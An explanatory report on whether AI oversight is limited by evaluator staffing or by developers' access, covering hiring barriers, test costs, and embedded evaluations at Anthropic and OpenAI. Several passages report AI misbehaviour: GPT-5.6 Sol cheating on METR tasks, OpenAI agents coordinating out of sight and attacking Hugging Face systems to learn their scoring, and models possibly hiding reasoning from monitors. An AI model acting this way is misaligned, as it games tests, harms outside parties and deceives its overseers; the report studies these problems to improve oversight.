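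Pay explains only part of this. The ordinary federal pay scale was capped at $197,200 in 2026, and the US Treasury's *IT Specialist (AI) Job in Location Negotiable After Selection* (2026) offered between $89,508 and that maximum. The top of the range is only slightly less than UK AISI's £156,000, but it attracts less talent in the United States, where the leading developers bid for the same people. The Institute for Law & AI judged that existing pay ceilings would probably prevent the government from keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries.

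Hiring is also slow. The institute found that even the government's faster routes routinely took three to six months. Specialists who need to see secret material also need a security clearance, which adds several months at the lower level and can take more than a year at the highest. Usually only citizens can get one, which excludes many AI experts living in the United States. The institute focused mainly on bringing in outside experts during an emergency, but most of these obstacles also affect ordinary recruitment.

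Federal conflict-of-interest rules may also require AI experts to sell their shares in former employers before they can work on anything that affects those companies. The institute thought few people would give up their shares for a short period of public service. Restrictions on the work they could do after leaving government might put others off.

The institute also expected that the administration's efforts to shrink the federal workforce would prevent much permanent hiring. CAISI's size therefore reflects political choices as well as the labour market. The US government spends $10 million on evaluation, so it hasn't tested whether it could recruit as many people as the British did.

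### Delays that more staff would not shorten

Some delays are set by law, and hiring more evaluators would not have shortened them. The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers could have broken the rules during that year without risking a fine. The Commission used the time to receive information from developers, hold compliance talks and prepare for enforcement.

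In the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, legislators then postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for technical standards, the detailed requirements that companies would use to show compliance.

The law also has gaps that hiring can't fix. According to the *New York Times* investigation, it was unclear whether the AI Act covered the Hugging Face incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. If that reading is right, the AI Office's new powers may be weakest before release, when Apollo Research thinks outside checks are most needed.

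Senior appointments can take even longer than ordinary ones. The AI Office has a lead scientific adviser who helps with model evaluation. Applications for the post closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about 19 months later, at the end of July 2026. The office kept working in the meantime, but its new specialists had less senior guidance on which tests to build.

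When an agency's mandate expands, new staff can go to the added duties instead of the original task. The 53 people in Bertuzzi's report were partly for additional duties, because the Commission wanted the AI Office to take over more of the law's enforcement from national authorities. The office now supervises some AI products as well as the underlying models, so adding staff doesn't necessarily lead to more checks on frontier developers.

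UK AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The new US administration renamed the US institute the same year and shifted its emphasis towards standards and national security. A new name need not interrupt technical work, but people deciding whether to leave a secure job to join an institute may wonder what they will be working on in two years.

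Voss told *Politico* that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such fast-changing developments. He has also wanted more staff for years, so he evidently thinks both the methods and the staffing are problems. These need different remedies, since a parliament can pay for more evaluators in its next budget but has to change the law or the procedures to let them start sooner.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

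New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools, Local Law 144, is a smaller case in which the duty to audit already existed. It covers certain automated tools for screening job applicants or staff up for promotion. An independent auditor must check each tool for race and sex bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. Because employers pay the auditors, the department didn't need to do any bias audits itself and only had to find the employers that hadn't had one.

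In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well the department was enforcing the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Misdirected calls may partly explain the low number. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75 percent didn't reach the right place.

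The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may not be violations, because an employer that publishes no audit might not be using a tool that the law covers. But the gap is large enough to raise doubts about the department's own review.

This looks like a failure of state capacity that had little to do with a shortage of AI specialists. The Comptroller's office is a general auditor, and it found more problems in the same companies. Routing telephone calls correctly and checking whether a company has published a document don't require machine-learning expertise, so the department could have done much better in the existing labour market.

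Better staff wouldn't have solved everything, because the law let employers decide whether it applied to them. It covered only tools that largely determined or replaced a human decision, and a company could conclude that its software did neither. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, volunteers searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, had decided that it didn't cover their tools, or didn't use such tools.

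The volunteers had time to look, but they had no right to see how the employers made hiring decisions. An inspector could ask an employer which tools it used and how much weight managers gave to the scores. That would have required the city to send inspectors without waiting for complaints and to write a definition that gave employers less room to exempt themselves.

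## Compute, test material and testing time

An evaluator with enough staff still has to run the tests, and this costs more as models improve. For example, in its best-known measurement, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and estimates the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

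METR can only find this point if the model fails some of the tasks, so testing a better model requires longer tasks. A model that works for hours reads and writes far more text, and developers charge for text by the token (a word or part of one). METR also has to pay people to complete the tasks, and longer tasks take them more time.

Repetition multiplies the cost. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time. After ten attempts, the standard error of its measured success rate, which shows how far off such a figure typically is, would be

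√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.16

or 16 percentage points. Halving the error to 8 points takes 40 attempts.

Extra attempts don't help much if there are too few hard tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The top of the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times METR's best estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others.

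### What one evaluation might cost

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of timing people on the other 26 long tasks and testing one model on all 31.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a study in which METR compared the cost of using people and AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. METR priced human work at $150 an hour and gave each of six models a budget of $10,000.

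Everyday agent work seems to be much cheaper. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers for tokens. A Russian news report on the same figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $421 for eight hours of agent work. This may be too low, because if 5.7 is a mean, heavy users raise it, and the median researcher got fewer hours of work for the $2,400.

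Suppose three people complete each of the 26 tasks in eight hours, the minimum for this group, and the model attempts each of the 31 tasks ten times.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human times | 26 tasks × 3 people × 8 hours × $150 | $93,600 |
| Agent runs, low estimate | 31 tasks × 10 attempts × $421 | $130,510 |
| Agent runs, high estimate | 31 tasks × 10 attempts × $10,000 | $3,100,000 |

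The total is about $224,000 to $3.2 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks and checking the results. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a whole assessment at their lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000, so this one set of tests could fit within that budget or cost several times as much. At the high estimate, the $71 million that METR raised would pay for about 22 such evaluations if none of it went to salaries.

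An evaluator can reuse human completion times for the next model but has to run the agents again. Human work would still cost more over time because the tasks have to get longer. Newsroom America reports that METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, or increasing eightfold in a year. Timing people on 26 tasks of 64 hours each would cost about $750,000, and more if some people gave up. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* wrote that METR's incomplete set of human times had already taken several researcher-years.

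Whether better human times are worth the money depends on whether the goal is to measure how fast time horizons are growing or how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, treating the human times in different ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than others. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggested that allowing for noise in the human times might lower frontier models' horizons by about 30 percent, though METR couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent.

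Someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving can probably accept this uncertainty, but it is a bigger problem for an auditor checking a claim that a model can't do a week's work on its own. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's sample of people is so small and biased that we can learn almost nothing about AI's wider effects from the results. More money could at least buy a larger and more varied sample.

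### Tests that become too easy

METR built its original tasks for weaker models. Most took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could only say that the model's time horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." When Anthropic's Mythos reached about 16 hours, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that it had "broken" METR's graph.

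The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only because METR counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. The same tasks would still be hard enough if METR required success 80 or 95 percent of the time. This is a good point about models that people rely on at work. It is less reassuring about dangerous abilities, because an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of success, five attempts give

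1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

or a 97 percent chance of at least one success. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore needs tasks that the model almost never completes.

Cheating by the tested model can also leave evaluators without usable results on hard tasks. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at anywhere from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data on several long tasks.

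Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on 20 November 2026. It added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work, such as designing new evaluations. The longer tasks should let METR distinguish between models that were too capable for the old suite.

Even after the update, METR had much better measurements of work that a computer can mark automatically than of work that it can't. A model's choice of research direction, for example, is hard to score because people may disagree about it and its results may take months to appear. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

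Open-ended tests also need human markers, and the evaluator has to pay them again for each model. If marking took two hours per attempt, ten attempts at each of 31 tasks would take 620 hours, or more than 15 weeks of full-time work for one person.

Test material for hacking is also expensive, because evaluators may have to buy information about undisclosed software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that his company had received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had made public. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose much of its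 value as a test once the software's maker fixed it.

One frontier developer dismissed Canal's concern and said its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. This would be cheaper, but the model might then probe systems whose owners hadn't agreed to a test, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face earlier that month.

### Testing windows and rate limits

Some testers told Axios that their time with models before release had shrunk from weeks to days. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and they quickly reached the rate limit and couldn't run large or thorough evaluations.

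A rate limit can look like a shortage of computing power, but the evaluator can't solve it with money. Take the 310 agent runs from the cost estimate and suppose each lasts eight hours. If the connection allows five runs at once, they take

310 ÷ 5 × 8 = 496 hours

or almost 21 days. In a five-day window, the evaluator could complete 75 of them, less than a quarter. If the developer allowed 40 at once, all 310 would finish in under three days. Hiring more people or raising more money would change neither figure.

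A larger team could still make better use of the five days by preparing the tests on public models beforehand, choosing the 75 most informative runs, and reading the results as they arrived. An evaluator with few staff might spend half that time getting its software to work.

However, extra staff can only partly make up for a short testing period. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast AI development there was speeding up. Doing those 44 person-weeks of work in one week would take 44 people, more than the 25 technical staff METR lists, and would leave them little time to follow up on anything unexpected.

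### Who pays for computing

The major AI companies give METR free computing credits in exchange for help with testing their models, according to The Indian Express. Once a model is public, an evaluator could use grants to buy the same computing at the normal price. Before release, the evaluator may not have that option, because the model usually runs only on machines that the developer controls.

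Public computers have the same limitation. UK AISI has priority use of government-funded machines, which helps it study open-weight models and develop its own tests, but it can't run a closed model on them unless the developer hands over the weights. Extra government spending on computing for evaluators will therefore help less if developers keep their models on their own servers.

Credits create a weaker conflict of interest than cash because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them. But if a developer withdrew its credits, the evaluator might have to run fewer tests or pay for them itself. On the high estimate above, running the same tests on the same model would cost it $3.1 million. An evaluator that depends on credits therefore has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if it never accepts a payment.

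Credits could also influence which questions get answered. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest time horizons, so they have a commercial reason to support that measurement. They have less reason to pay for thousands of attempts to break their safeguards. METR does publish unwelcome results, such as its report that it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. But it would be safer if the developer committed to a fixed amount of computing before testing began and couldn't reduce it after seeing the first results.

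### Sorting the shortages

Shortages can be classified by who could fix them. A shortage is one of capacity if the evaluator could fix it by hiring or spending, without the developer's agreement, and a restriction on access if only the developer could fix it.

| Shortage | What would relieve it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit or shared connection | The developer raises the limit | Access |
| No measured human times | The evaluator pays skilled people to do the tasks | Capacity |
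| Too few hard tasks | The evaluator hires people to write them | Capacity |
| No undisclosed software flaws to test with | The evaluator buys or finds them | Capacity |
| Computing for a public model | Grants or developer credits | Mostly capacity |
| Computing for an unreleased model | The developer supplies it, or allows outside machines to run the model | Mostly access |
| Short testing window | More days, or more staff and better preparation | Both |
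| No reliable way to score open-ended work | Research into new methods | Mostly capacity, but money may not produce a method in time |

When an evaluator runs out of time, the unfinished tests don't by themselves show whether capacity or access was the limit, so people who hold either view can cite them. Suppose an evaluator has five days and finishes half its tests. A larger team with its tests ready might have finished more, but so might the same team if the developer had given it ten days.

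METR's public measurements provide clearer evidence of limited capacity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may measure public models late or skip them "due to our limited capacity". Anyone can use these models, so withheld access probably doesn't explain most of the delay. But if METR relies on credits from developers to run the tests, its capacity still depends partly on them.

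The lack of hard tests can also support either view. On the capacity view, evaluators need more people to write tasks. On the access view, a developer could make some artificial tasks unnecessary by letting evaluators study records of what its models already do in real work. METR partly used this approach during its 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the approach worked.

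Evaluators could make such disputes easier to settle by recording why any planned test didn't happen, for example because nobody was free, the budget had run out, or the developer had capped use of the model. The testers who spoke to Axios described all these pressures together, so their accounts don't show how many tests each one prevented.

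## What outside teams achieved when developers granted deep access

From August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few outside teams much more access than evaluators usually get, including to internal documents, unreleased models and staff. The teams stayed small, so these cases are the most direct evidence on whether access or capacity limits oversight. If only a shortage of skilled people limited oversight, the extra access should have made little difference to what the teams found.

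### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that an AI model acts on its own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. It argued that this risk was very low for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a small team checked that argument between 20 August and 28 October.

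Anthropic gave the team the unredacted report, a review of it by Anthropic's own staff, samples of the company's test data, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that the company knew of no reason why the model's chain of thought might mislead a reader.

In one of its answers, Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought, meaning that it had hardly rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote while reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out reasoning that would alarm people. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

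A much larger team testing only the public model would have had little chance of discovering this. But access alone wasn't enough, because Anthropic's own staff already had the information. The discovery also required someone who knew what to ask, and a small team was enough for that.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It thought Opus 4 might be able to reason about harmful goals without writing anything down, which made METR slightly less confident in that conclusion. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the earlier ones.

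METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is a weak check.

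A later review by METR (2026), published in May 2026, was less favourable. It concluded that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey's sample size and wording made it poor evidence about risk. METR published this serious disagreement even though it depended on Anthropic for access, which is some evidence against the worry that evaluators soften their findings.

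### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR did not get a reliable figure when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, despite having good access to the model. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and answers to a risk questionnaire. This was more access than customers get, but METR did not consider it deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended mainly on how the team counted the model's attempts to cheat. Excluding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper bound is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of its figures robust.

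METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, and those take time to invent. More staff to rerun the same tests or more access to the same model would not have fixed the problem.

METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the developer's own numbers partly replaced the independent measurement.

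METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected the model's bad behaviour and told METR about it. But METR warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. It said an ordinary pre-release test could not determine whether this had happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR said this review hadn't changed its conclusions or tone.

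### Two short projects inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident by Wijk and colleagues, published in August 2026, took three people six days on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI's test scored them, rather than steal the answers.

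Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems, but only OpenAI had the agents' messages, and outside researchers could not have reconstructed them, however many were involved. Access therefore made the investigation possible, but the team was so small and its visit so short that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents.

In the other project, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's agent monitoring for three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, and reported on it in October 2026. OpenAI let them see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but somebody accompanied them on site and their OpenAI devices never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

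OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities METR and Redwood found that affected its production safeguards, but the two teams had not verified the fixes. They had assessed the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. A later check would have needed more of their time and another invitation.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

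### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its longest finished project of this kind, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. The project ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staffing was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over 11 weeks, that is about 28 weeks of full-time work for one person.

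In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the access Anthropic gave it. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about the question met often with METR's team and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for it.

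METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. This index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

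Access to unreleased models mattered for this estimate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once but not otherwise sped up. Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 times, so METR's headline number wasn't completely new. METR's main contribution was to check the data as an outsider.

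METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it wasn't confident in this finding. A team with only the first batch of data might have published a view that METR later abandoned.

METR also read the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic had issued in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was literally consistent with that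 number, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The comparison required access to both versions but very little labour.

### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's account of the 11-week study. In return, METR could state that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

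METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. It was not allowed to describe important intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for such an important question. Members of the METR team also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, which makes it harder for readers to treat the team's conclusion as a simple reading of the data.

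Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

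The second reason is serious, because an explanation of why Anthropic's research had sped up could also show competitors how to speed up theirs. But it doesn't explain why METR should be the only outsider to see the evidence. Mowshowitz, who would have preferred fewer redactions, suggested that Congress should obtain the full report. A second group of evaluators could also examine the same evidence in confidence and say whether they agreed. That would partly make up for the redactions without telling competitors anything, but checking secret evidence this way would require more skilled people.

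Anthropic's redactions in 2025 had caused no such dispute. METR compared the full and public versions of the sabotage report and judged the cuts small and reasonable. The later study was about what was making Anthropic faster, and the evidence was also some of the company's most valuable information. Publication disputes will probably get worse as evaluators ask more important questions, even if developers act in good faith.

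Two other events affect how far readers can trust the result. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny reports both events from METR's disclosures. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

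### Employee-level access and Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, during the 11-week study, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access close to that of its own employees. McCandlish described the arrangement as separate from the study. The six have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

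Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what was removed. As written, these terms are better than those of the 11-week study, which let Anthropic cut anything that wasn't already public. They followed difficult talks. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though one of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more open.

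Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Biologists who understand AI testing are among the scarcest people in the field. SecureBio already has these skills, but it has the narrowest access, which limits its work, and the weakest right to publish. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

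Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators needed expertise in testing frontier models, including in how such tests can go wrong, and should hold no shares in the company they assess. These conditions are reasonable, but Anthropic decides who meets them. If few organisations reach the third tier, outsiders may struggle to tell whether few candidates were qualified or Anthropic wanted to admit only a few.

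### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will examine different things.

Apollo has the most detailed plan. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working against the company's intentions, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. The plan gives Apollo access to much of the training history that it had earlier argued outsiders needed.

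METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date for misbehaviour, including failures the company's own tests may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. It has also agreed in principle to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training.

Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is less clearly oversight because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report from The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

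The agreements disappointed people who remembered that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

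Apollo's assessors may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can propose more employees for approval, but someone with bad news may be reluctant to have their name given to OpenAI.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This restriction makes additional Apollo staff more valuable, since a bigger team would have more time to find a document or run a test that proved the point.

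OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI's promise not to conceal unfavourable data also covers what it shows the assessors. Apollo may find that promise hard to check, because it would have to know what OpenAI had left out.

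### The limits that teams and developers reported

The table includes what evaluators said they could not do. For the two embedded teams whose work had only begun or not yet started, it includes the restrictions in their agreements. "Method" means that nobody had a reliable way to answer the question.

| Assessment | Limit | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report | METR could not verify estimates of effective compute | Access |
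| Sabotage report | METR interviewed only one employee | Capacity or access |
| Sabotage report | METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist | Publication |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating left no robust time horizon | Method |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR could not check whether later models were learning to evade monitoring | Access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on non-public information | Publication |
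| Hugging Face incident | AI agents did much of the analysis because three people had only six days | Capacity |
| OpenAI's monitoring | The evaluators had not verified the fixes | Capacity or access |
| OpenAI's monitoring | The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose redactions | Publication |
| Speed-up at Anthropic | Anthropic withheld some data and excluded some interview topics | Access |
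| Speed-up at Anthropic | Anthropic dropped the check on how it divided its compute | Access |
| Speed-up at Anthropic | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence | Publication |
| Speed-up at Anthropic | The benchmarks were becoming too easy and covered only well-specified tasks | Method |
| METR's six at Anthropic | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Access |
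| METR's six at Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Publication |
| Apollo's six at OpenAI | Only agreed claims, models, periods and employees | Access |
| Apollo's six at OpenAI | OpenAI can redact evidence and must confirm employees' statements | Publication |

Of the 17 limits, six concern access, six concern publication and two concern method. Only one is clearly a shortage of capacity, and two could concern either capacity or access. Even the Hugging Face team would have needed OpenAI's permission to bring in more people.

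The last four rows unfairly favour the access view because they come from contracts, which list what a developer forbids but not whether the evaluator has enough staff. Of the 13 remaining limits, eight still concern access or publication, one concerns capacity, two concern method, and two are unclear.

Counting limits also gives minor and major ones equal weight, and the total depends on how they are grouped. Someone could count the loss of Anthropic's evidence as three limits, or several restrictions as one. The findings are better evidence than the totals. METR corrected a statement about training pressure, compared a private estimate with its public wording, and used scores from unreleased models. A larger team without that access could have done none of these things. Access was a real limit in all three cases because changing how much METR had would have changed what it could do.

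This evidence comes from a handful of projects at two companies that had agreed to them. METR took part in every finished project, so the results may reflect one organisation's skill more than the abilities of evaluators in general. Its staff also chose questions that suited them. Measuring the pace of AI research is close to METR's usual work, but a deep check of biological risk would have needed people with other skills. An organisation without those people would probably never have proposed such a check, so its shortage would not appear in the table.

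The developers supplied labour as well as access. METR's team at Anthropic would have achieved less without the two researchers the company lent it to gather data. A company that disliked the assessment could have lent nobody, and METR might then have needed several more staff to reach the same result. The agreements were also not entirely voluntary. OpenAI said its program supported commitments it had made in a White House accord, and California sued OpenAI over its safety record around the time it announced the four assessors.

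Selective reporting by evaluators could bias the table in either direction. An evaluator has more reason to report that a developer withheld data than to admit that its own staff missed something, but it also has a reason not to offend a developer that might invite it back. A much better test would be to give two teams of different sizes the same access to the same company, but nobody has done this yet.

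### Whether six people can audit a frontier developer

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access to Anthropic but said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that this access gives reviewers as much material to read as employees produce. He said six people reading training records, incident reports and test results while designing their own tests would spend most of their time keeping up. He thought banks were a poor comparison because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

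Krell had seen two auditors at a large organisation find real problems in the areas they reached, while the areas they didn't reach stayed unknown. A simple calculation with invented numbers supports him. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 internal documents reveal a serious problem, and the evaluators read 500 chosen at random. The chance that they read at least one of the ten is about

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

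or 40 percent. If twice as many people read 1,000 documents, the chance rises to about 65 percent. Extra staff would help a lot, but even the larger team would miss the problem about a third of the time.

However, good evaluators choose what to read, so an employee who tells them which folder to open could help more than doubling the team. Von Arx similarly said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Restricting whom evaluators may talk to therefore also makes a small team less efficient, and Krell's objection about staff is partly an objection about access.

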